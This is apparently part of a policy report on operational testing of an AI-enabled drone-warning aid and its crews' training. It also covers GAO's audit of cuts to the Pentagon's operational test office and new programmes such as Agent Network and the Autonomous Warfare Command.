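| Confidence | Does the crew have confidence in the aid and understand its decisions? | Trust ratings beside the crew's actual decisions |
| Response to unexpected behaviour | Does the crew notice a fault and limit the damage? | Time to notice, the action taken and whether the next drone gets through |
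| Instructions and resources | Do the manual, spare parts and technical help let the crew keep the aid working? | Steps that crews cannot follow and faults they cannot repair |
| Teaming | Does the crew with its aid protect the base? | The result of the whole mission |

Under the first item, testers describe the work before they judge it. They also answer a question about what could stop the system, which is close to listing defeaters. An army that already has such a list can give it to the testers.

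Usability results help to explain accuracy results. If several operators miss a drone after selecting the wrong object, the remedy may be larger symbols on the display. A longer course might teach operators to work around small symbols, but they would probably make the same mistake again when tired.

The manual defines workload as how much work "the system can handle". This could mean how many flags the software can process or, since the manual elsewhere counts the human as part of the system, how many the crew can check. Neither reading covers how hard the crew finds the job. A crew might clear every flag on the first night and be exhausted by the third. DOT&E, which puts more emphasis on the operator, considers it more critical than ever to measure workload, fatigue and frustration, and notes that surveys are often the only way to do so. The test plan for the aid should therefore specify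 both a flag count and a crew survey.

Operators most need to be able to predict what the aid will do when conditions are outside its normal working range. Testers could show operators a low, slow drone in heavy rain and ask whether the aid will flag it. Answering "I don't know, so I would search by eye" is better than guessing correctly.

Confidence is the weakest of the eight items because the manual requires testers to evaluate whether the crew has confidence in the aid, but not whether that confidence is justified. A crew that believed every flag would be confident, but mostly without good reason. To measure calibrated reliance, testers need to compare the crew's decisions on the aid's correct flags with its decisions on the false ones.

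A test of unexpected behaviour has to continue after the crew notices the problem. If the aid flags 40 objects in a minute, an operator may switch it off at once and still fail to find the hostile drone among them. An army should count that as a failure, because the item on unexpected behaviour covers preventing a bad outcome for the mission.

The seventh item covers instructions and resources but does not name training. A tester could confirm that the manual covers a dead telephone line without checking whether the course gave crews practice with one. Training is part of the evaluation because the instruction's definition of suitability includes it. The last item, teaming, depends on all the others, and a good overall result can hide a weakness in any of them. For example, the base may be safe one night only because an experienced crew chief corrected a confused operator.

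None of the eight has a pass mark. The manual requires testers to define what makes a test adequate, but both of its examples concern the data given to the software, not how many crews should take part or how closely they should resemble the eventual users.

### A test of the warning aid

An operational test might use 20 two-person crews, chosen at random from ordinary units some weeks after they take the standard course. It might also use another ten crews that have never used the aid and defend bases by the army's existing method.

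| Part | Crews | What happens | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 20, with the aid | Hostile drones arrive among the usual birds and friendly aircraft | Training and procedures |
| Fault night | The same 20, with the aid | The screen freezes once, a drone follows, and later the telephone fails | Intervention and procedures |
| Unaided night | The same 20, with the aid off | Drones arrive as on the ordinary night | Ability to carry on without the aid |
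| Existing method | 10 others, without the aid | Drones arrive as on the ordinary night | Whether the aid improves on current practice |
| Free play | 6 of the 20, with the aid | An opposing team chooses its own tactics | Unplanned uses and unforeseen weaknesses |

Testers would stage an average of four hostile drones on each ordinary night, 80 in all. The number should vary from none to eight, so that a crew that has seen four cannot assume no more are coming. An average of four is twice the usual number and may make the crews more alert than they would be in service. Fewer drones would be more realistic but would give the testers less data.

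Testers should also vary the order of the nights, so that practice does not favour one condition. They should keep crews that have finished the fault night away from those that have not, so that the freeze comes as a surprise.

### Keeping the test secret from the developer

The manual separates four sets of data. Developers use the training set to teach the model and the validation set to adjust it. They share a third set with the testers to check the finished model. The fourth, the independent test set, must contain no examples from the other three, and the testers must not show it to the developers. It should include both familiar conditions and new ones.

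For the warning aid, the independent set could include recordings from a coast the contractor has never visited and of a drone type that is not in the training recordings. The testers could run the software on these before the live test, then fly the most difficult types against the crews. If the aid misses a new type and the crews find it by eye, that supports the claim that crews keep searching where the aid has flagged nothing.

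The secrecy rule applies to the software developers, but a training course can also prepare people for a particular test. Instructors who knew that the screen would freeze at four in the morning might, with good intentions, mention freezes more often that week. The testers should therefore keep their scenarios from the course staff too. The programme manager appoints a "trusted agent" to help the testers choose and maintain the test data, who will need to keep the details from colleagues who want the aid to pass.

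The Department of Defense lets independent testers use earlier developmental results if a formal review finds the data suitable. The review must consider whether later changes to the system have affected the data. Suppose 19 of the 20 crews notice the frozen screen, and the review accepts the earlier trial in which 11 of 12 did. The combined result of 30 out of 32 would support, with 95 per cent confidence, a claim that about eight crews in ten will notice. The first trial alone supported only two in three. But if the earlier crews saw the freeze on a busy screen in the afternoon, the testers should not combine the results.

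DOT&E wants to go further and greatly reduce, or even eliminate, the traditional separation of contractor, developmental and operational tests. Operational testers could then find problems while the developer can still fix them cheaply. For claims about the people who use the system, though, the benefit depends on who took part in the tests. If the contractor's own staff sorted a thousand flags, testers would learn little about ordinary crews, however early they received the data.

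### Comparison with crews that have no aid

The unaided crews that learned their job with the aid show how well crews perform when it breaks. They may search badly because the course gave them little practice without it, so comparing aided crews with them could make the aid look better than it is. The ten crews that use the existing method show how well crews would perform if the army did not buy the aid.

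Suppose crews with the aid give a timely warning of nine drones in ten, and crews using the existing method do almost as well, with fewer false alarms. The training claim could be true, but the purchase would still be hard to justify. If the existing crews warned of only six in ten, an army might accept an aid that narrowly missed its pass mark. The testers should report how crews with the aid perform against both the pass mark and the existing method, because the official who approves fielding has to choose between the aid and that method.

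With only ten crews in the second group, a small difference could easily be due to chance. The testers should also record how tired each group was at the end of the night, because an aid that leaves the score unchanged but lets a crew keep watch for a week may still be worth having.

### Free play

In a free-play exercise, testers set safety limits and a general mission, then let the crews and an opposing team decide what to do. Manual 5000.101 does not use the term. It does require testers to document unexpected outcomes, but it defines emergent behaviour as something that arises from components inside an AI system. That definition would not cover a crew inventing a new use for an aid that is working normally.

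The practices that users invent can matter more than faults in the equipment. A crew might turn down the warning tone because it wakes people in the next shelter. The crew chief might doze and trust the operator to call. Gunners nearby might ask the operator to read out the bearing of each flag, which would turn a warning aid into a targeting aid. The army would then have to consider the rules on semi-autonomous weapons, even though nobody had connected the aid to a weapon.

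The opposing team may also find weaknesses that the planners missed. For example, it might send three cheap drones from the north and a fourth from the south while both crew members are watching the first three. After the exercise, testers should ask the crews why they departed from the procedure, since some departures will be improvements.

Free play should come after the scored nights, so that crews do not use what they learn from it during scoring. It also has to appear in the approved plan, because testers may not make unapproved changes once a test has begun. The plan can state who takes part, how long the exercise lasts and when a safety officer will stop it, while leaving the tactics open. Because every crew faces different events, testers cannot calculate a failure rate from the results. But if two of the six crews turn down the volume of the tone, the testers can investigate by putting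 other crews in the same situation and counting how many do the same.

### What would defeat the training claim

The training claim is that graduates of the standard course act in time on 95 per cent of the correct flags and raise no more than one false alarm a night. The testers should decide before the first night of testing which results would count against the claim.

If the aid flags 76 of the 80 hostile drones on the ordinary nights, crews that just meet the standard will dismiss or act too late on about four of those flags. They would mishandle eight or more only about 4 per cent of the time, so eight mishandled flags would be good evidence that the claim is false. The limit for false alarms is an average of 20 over 20 nights, and crews that just met it would produce 29 or more only about 3 per cent of the time.

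These calculations treat every flag and every night as independent. If two crews accounted for all eight lost flags, the testers would have found two poorly prepared crews and should investigate them before blaming the course. If eight different crews lost one flag each, the problem would look more general.

The test can readily show that a course is poor, but showing that it meets the standard would take far more flags. Even if the crews failed to act on only four of the 76 flags, the true share on which they act could be as low as about 88 per cent. The assurance case should give this lower figure as well as the score.

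Even if crews lose eight flags, the course might not be at fault. Testers could have a few instructors work the same kind of night for comparison. If the instructors lose as many flags, the display or the procedure is probably at fault, because more teaching is unlikely to make crews better prepared than their instructors. If the instructors lose almost none, the graduates probably need more practice or a refresher. The test would also fail to support the claim, whatever the score, if the crews had received private coaching beyond the standard course.

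The Department of Defense requires test reports to include actionable recommendations. In this case the testers might recommend two more days of practice with missed drones, a clearer display, or use only at bases with fewer than 200 objects a night until another test shows that crews can cope with more. They can recommend that the army delay fielding, but they cannot order it to. The instruction also requires planners to allow time and money to make corrections and check them before the next decision. Otherwise, an official who received a critical report would have to choose between an unbudgeted delay and an aid with a known weakness.

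### What testers found in fiscal 2025

The operational test office published 28 evaluations of individual systems in fiscal 2025. It had enough evidence to judge the operational suitability of 13 systems, and found three suitable, two partly suitable and eight unsuitable. The shortfalls among the other ten were in reliability, availability, safety and training, but the summary does not give the number of systems with each kind.

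The office found three of 13 systems suitable in 2025, or 23 per cent, compared with 77 of 159, or 48 per cent, over the previous nine years. The drop may be partly chance, since a 48 per cent rate would produce three or fewer out of 13 about 6 per cent of the time. The office also evaluates different systems each year.

DOT&E lists poor human-systems integration and insufficient training and technical manuals among the common problems its tests reveal. It commonly recommends that programmes fix such problems before fielding. This is evidence that weak training courses reach operational testing despite the earlier reviews, although it does not show how often.

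The summary does not link training findings to named programmes or separate AI-enabled systems from others. The annual report covers many systems, including the Army's integrated air and missile defence system, its IVAS headset for soldiers and the Navy's uncrewed MQ-25 aircraft, but the totals do not show whether any of these had a training problem. They also include no failure rate for courses on AI. An assurance case for the warning aid could cite the report to justify testing the aid's course thoroughly, but would need the aid's own results for everything else.

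The office judged testing adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. The shortcomings included tests on equipment that differed from what the services would field and a lack of operational testing before early fielding. Either would matter for the aid. For example, crews might perform well in tests with a display that differs from the one soldiers receive.

### When to test again

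Under the Department of Defense's instruction, follow-on tests can examine a modified system, declining performance, a new environment or mission, or a new threat. They can also check that the developer has corrected earlier faults. Programme managers must work with testers to set clear, measurable triggers for these tests, and systems that change quickly need more frequent testing. To this list, Manual 5000.101 adds model updates, new sensors or data feeds, and drift, a gradual change in performance as conditions move away from those in the training data.

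Neither document lists a shorter course or a different kind of crew as a trigger for a new test. A programme that shortened the warning aid's course could therefore argue that it needed no new test, and the testers could reply that the instruction defines training as part of the system. It would be safer for the test strategy to list such changes as triggers.

| Change | Trigger | Test to repeat |
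|---|---|---|
| New software version | Any retraining, or any change to the display | Replay the withheld recordings, then test crews who know the old version if the flags or display differ |
| Drift | More than 95 false flags in a week | Check the model and the local sky, then retest flag sorting |
| New threat | A report of a drone type that the aid has not faced | Fly that type against the aid and several crews |
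| New place or use | More than 200 objects a night, or help with aiming weapons | A new operational test |
| Changed training | A shorter course or different practice | Test new graduates against both pass marks |
| Changed crew | One operator in place of two, or a different source of recruits | Repeat the ordinary and fault nights |
| Passage of time | One year without a test of ordinary crews | A small sample with the aid on and off |

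The limit of 95 is based on the aid's usual rate of about 70 false flags a week. Random variation alone would rarely take the count above the limit. Flocks of birds would make the real count vary more, so the army should adjust the limit after a few months.

To monitor misses, the army could fly 20 of its own drones past the base every three months. An aid that still missed 5 per cent of drones would miss four or more of the 20 less than 2 per cent of the time, so four misses would be a clear warning. But if the miss rate had risen to 20 per cent, only about three in five of these tests would produce four or more misses. The army should therefore combine results from several bases that use the same version of the aid.

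The manual tells testers to automate as much as possible. A computer can replay thousands of recordings overnight after an update, but checking whether a crew has adjusted to the new flags takes longer and requires bringing crews together. An army that receives monthly updates will have to choose which ones justify this. It could limit the number of these sessions by releasing minor changes in batches. The manual also requires support for going back to an earlier version if a new one performs badly, but operators who have adapted to the new version may then need a briefing on the old one.

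The Pentagon has an urgent procedure for buying equipment that it can field in less than two years, and an army could easily buy a counter-drone aid this way. The instruction generally exempts such programmes from follow-on operational tests, although they must plan an assessment after deployment. Manual 5000.101 still requires the programme manager to set criteria for further testing, and for an urgent purchase those criteria may be the only reason independent testers return after the first assessment.

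## Audits of how much independent testing is done

A trigger for new tests is of little use if no independent tester has time to run them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to cut its staff. Between January and June 2026, GAO examined whether the office still had the people it needed. The auditors compared staffing records from before and after the order, and interviewed officials from the office, the Deputy Secretary's staff and the Pentagon's human resources service. They also reviewed documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which provides the office with analysts and manages its test data. They did not inspect weapons or interview the troops who use them.

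### Staff and programmes

The order cut the office from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30, according to passages from GAO's briefing that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quoted in a letter to Hegseth. Of the original positions, 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. By January 2026 the office had 45 positions.

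| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The column for May 2025 adds up to only 89 positions. The other 37 may have included those in a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which the office abolished, according to Military Times. If that directorate employed specialists in learned software, the office has lost some of the people it would want for testing the warning aid.

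The land area would probably oversee the aid. In January 2026 the area had about a quarter of its original positions, the smallest share of any part of the office in the table.

The oversight list also shrank. It held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The office had about two programmes for each authorised civilian position before the order and almost four in January 2026. These ratios are rough, because the positions include administrators and exclude military staff, but they suggest that each person's workload grew even though the list became shorter. An official with twice as many programmes might still read the warning aid's test plan but have no time to attend on the night when testers freeze the screen.

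Some of the 92 programmes that left the list had completed their tests, others had merged or ended, and in other cases the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee the programme. A service can also test a weapon that is no longer on the list, so 92 is not a count of untested weapons.

For example, the office stopped overseeing operational testing of the Army's new XM7 rifle but kept oversight of its live-fire testing, which examines how well weapons kill and how well equipment survives attack. POGO objected that a soldier with the new rifle carries 140 rounds instead of 210, and that only an operational test can show whether a squad fights better with fewer, more powerful rounds, a computerised sight and new tactics. The office's annual report had given the rifle and sight a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure. The XM7 is not an AI system,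 but as with the warning aid, the question is whether ordinary troops do better with the new equipment than with the old.

### Gaps in expertise

Action officers, who assess particular weapon programmes, told GAO that after the cuts they were covering more programmes, programmes outside their field, or both. One shortage was in electronic warfare, according to Military Times. That would matter for the warning aid, because an enemy may try to jam its radar or fill the screen with false objects. An official who had never worked on jamming might approve a test plan that left it out, and the crews would then face jamming for the first time during an attack.

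The officers also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on the contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses. They lost secure rooms too, which made it harder to work on classified programmes. The office can catch up on two months of data, but replacing someone who knows how crews behave under jamming could take years.

### Programmes on the fast route

The Pentagon buys a growing number of systems through the middle tier of acquisition, a route that skips some of the usual steps to produce prototypes or field equipment quickly. In February 2026, the testing office's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, according to a GAO briefing quoted by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 for the testing office to oversee more of them.

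Action officers told GAO they worried that the services might choose this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law would otherwise require. GAO does not say that any service has done so. Judging by the figure of 15, a small counter-drone aid bought this way would probably reach the base without the office having approved its test plan. Showing that the reorganisation reduced coverage would require a count from before May 2025 for comparison.

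The law does not explicitly put these programmes under the office. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it suggested that Congress consider whether to require some form of oversight of the programmes. It also asked whether the director has enough authority over staffing, and whether the Pentagon should build its own store of test data so that a contract dispute cannot cut off access again.

### The case for the cuts

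In a memorandum of May 27, 2025, Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office, and that these hindered the rapid delivery of good equipment to troops. He ordered the office to eliminate such functions and keep the duties required by law. He expected this to save more than $300 million a year.

The argument about duplication has some basis, since the office analyses results that the service's agency has already analysed. Delay can also put troops at risk, because they face the enemy with old equipment while they wait for new. Hegseth said in a speech in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases so that fewer soldiers have to wait for equipment they need. GAO itself found that the changes had streamlined some of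 the office's processes.

But a second analysis is wasteful only if the first is reliable, and the army's agency belongs to the service that wants the warning aid. If the agency tested only experienced crews and reported that the training course worked, the office's separate review might be the last chance to notice that less experienced crews had not been tested. Hegseth's trade-off also assumes that a faulty system leads only to a failed purchase. A warning aid with an inadequate training course could fail during an attack, and the acquisition risk would then become an operational risk again.

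### The case against them

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the reorganisation "reckless and damaging". Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth in August 2026 that he had supplied no analysis to justify the cuts, and asked for the studies behind the reorganisation and the estimated savings. The office had also missed a deadline to report to Congress on how the changes affected its work, and still had not done so by May 2026.

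They also complained about rank. The order abolished the senior civilian deputies, who had dealt with the services' weapon buyers on nearly equal terms. Their replacements are lower-ranking action officers who do both jobs. A programme manager may find it easier to refuse an action officer's request for, say, ten more crews.

The critics' letter presents the warning that weapons are more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults as GAO's own finding, whereas GAO's summary attributes it to the action officers. The officers know the work best, but they also have an interest in a larger office. GAO itself concluded only that the cuts reduced the office's capacity and limit the depth and breadth of its oversight.

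Outsiders now have less information to judge by. By July 31, 2026, the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website, and readers now need a Pentagon access card to see them. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). This is a real danger, since a list of the conditions in which crews miss drones would help an attacker. But the reports were unclassified, and anyone who wanted copies had years to make them. The restriction mainly affects future findings and newcomers to the subject, such as a small company designing its first training course that wants to know why earlier ones failed.

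### Capacity and harm

GAO's audit supports the claim that, after the cuts, fewer people supervise tests, with less knowledge of some subjects. It cannot show that the cuts have led to a weapon hurting anyone, because GAO did not measure the condition of fielded equipment. The published figures also do not separate tests of training and crew performance from tests of engines or armour.

Measuring the harm would be difficult. An auditor could follow new systems through their first year in service and count the serious faults in training or procedures that crews discovered. But if one in 20 programmes on the fast route had such a fault, the 15 on the oversight list would have fewer than one between them on average, too few to compare with the other 95. The comparison might also be unfair, because the office may choose the riskiest programmes to oversee. Some effects of weak testing would also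 go unrecorded, such as crews failing to notice a frozen screen when nobody tests whether they do.

An assurance case for the warning aid should therefore not cite the audit as evidence that its crews are badly prepared. The case should name who approved the test plan, who watched the test and who analysed the results. If they all worked for the service that wanted the aid, a reviewer has reason to ask for the raw recordings.

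### Air Force measures of human performance

Even with enough staff, testers would still need to work out what to measure. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for writing and assessing measures of human-systems integration. The committee thought the service was good at testing how pilots work with their aircraft but neglected important aspects of how people work with AI. It struggled to evaluate the AI projects' methods because each project had improvised its own.

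It recommended that the Air Force set these measures during design and keep assessing them through testing and after fielding, including whether users trust a system and whether that trust is justified. For the warning aid, that would mean agreeing on how to score a crew's decisions about false flags before the contractor designed the display, then using the same score at the base a year later.

The committee also reported that the operational test office had not yet published formal guidance on AI. The Pentagon has since issued a 2024 test manual and other guidance, but these set no pass marks, so two Air Force programmes could follow all of it and still produce results that nobody could compare. The guidance also does not show whether the Air Force now has the repeatable process that the committee wanted.

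### Uneven practice in Army software

Ratanaphruks tried to estimate how far ten military software programmes, most of them the Army's, addressed human factors. She scored each programme on five equally weighted dimensions. Four covered how the Pentagon bought the software and how the contractor developed it, including whether soldiers tried early versions. The fifth covered results, including what official testers, auditors and the press reported about usability.

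The scores varied widely, with TITAN, an Army intelligence ground station, among the highest and DCGS-A, an older Army intelligence system, among the lowest. DCGS-A's usability problems had frustrated soldiers and led them to prefer commercial software. Programmes with higher scores on the first four dimensions tended to have better results. Recent programmes also tended to score higher than those that began before 2020.

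AFATDS, the Army's artillery software, was an exception. It came from more traditional contractors but scored well on both development practice and results. Its developers, with support from the Army's MANPRINT specialists, had held regular sessions with soldiers as they worked. The DCGS-A programme improved after it adopted newer development methods and changed contractors. An army could reasonably conclude that the type of contractor matters less than whether operators see the software early enough for their complaints to change it.

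The study is too weak to establish that. It covers only ten programmes and relies on public sources, which may omit a contractor's unpublicised work with users. Ratanaphruks acknowledges that newer programmes may look better partly because critics have had less time to find their faults. The type of purchase also counted towards a programme's score, so the finding that modern purchasing methods go with higher scores is partly a product of the scoring. The link between the first four dimensions and the fifth avoids most of this problem, but it rests on ten data points and one researcher's judgement.

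The study found that programmes on the fast route tended to score well for involving users, but by GAO's count the operational test office oversees only about one in seven of them. This is a difficulty because early contact with users and independent testing serve different purposes. Soldiers who spend six months suggesting changes to the warning aid's display will probably improve it, but they will also become some of the most experienced operators in the army. Their success with the finished aid would therefore be weak evidence of how well a crew fresh from a one-week course would use it.

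### AI agents for commanders

On June 25, 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents for planning battles and choosing targets. These agents are software that carries out a series of tasks with little step-by-step instruction. The Chief Digital and AI Office leads the project, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* describes the project as the second of seven "pace-setting projects" and lists predictive targeting among its first uses. The office's website, CDAO, describes the project's scope as everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

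*Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) describes AI agents that continuously search intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for a commander within seconds. People keep the authority to decide on targets. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight.

No independent test results for Agent Network appear to be public, nor does any course for the officers who will use it. Classified results may exist, and in June the project had only just begun. Still, the promised testing cannot yet serve as evidence. If the agents use language models, the special procedures in the Pentagon's AI test manual do not cover them, so the project will need its own methods.

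The department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that the network keeps "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". An assurance case would have to restate that as a claim testers could check. If the software offers an option every 30 seconds and an officer needs five minutes to examine the intelligence behind one, the officer can examine only 12 of the 120 options that arrive in an hour and has to accept or ignore the rest without checking them. The officer's name on every decision would not show that anyone had examined it. As with the Air Force's battle managers, testers would need to plant some unsound options and count how many the officers approve.

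### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. It would have some of the powers of an armed service and would spread drones and robots across all the services. A preparatory effort, Project Agincourt, will bring operators, engineers and companies together in short development cycles and move funding decisions closer to front-line units.

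The Pentagon will use realistic exercises and, when possible, combat to decide which systems it buys in quantity, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Combat tests equipment in ways no test range can match, because tired crews use it against a real enemy in whatever weather they get. Ukraine, which Hegseth cited as a model, has shown how quickly an army may need to adapt its drones.

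Combat is a poor substitute for an operational test of a crew. Nobody knows how many drones came near a base under attack, so nobody can calculate what share the warning aid's crew detected. Commanders may give the new equipment to their best soldiers. An engineer who is there to improve the software may also help operate it, which the rules for operational tests would normally forbid. A crew that fails to notice a frozen screen may not survive to report it. The army could still learn a good deal from combat recordings if the crews had first passed a test in which the testers knew where every drone was.

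The command may do more for training. The Pentagon plans new military specialities for people who work with autonomous systems. If operators spent a career in such a job, they could have months of instruction and regular practice, compared with one week and a refresher for the warning aid's crew. Independent testers would then have to draw their crews from that speciality, and earlier results from ordinary soldiers would no longer apply.

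A November 30 memorandum set the first deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Project Agincourt was to direct the services on career fields for robotics by December 4, 2026, and the command should reach an initial operating capability by October 1, 2027. Vincent's account of the milestones does not mention independent testing, and no test plan or training course for the command appears to be public. The project's leaders also intended to discuss its purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December. Congress could make independent tests a condition of those powers, but according to the memorandum, the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if no legislation passes.
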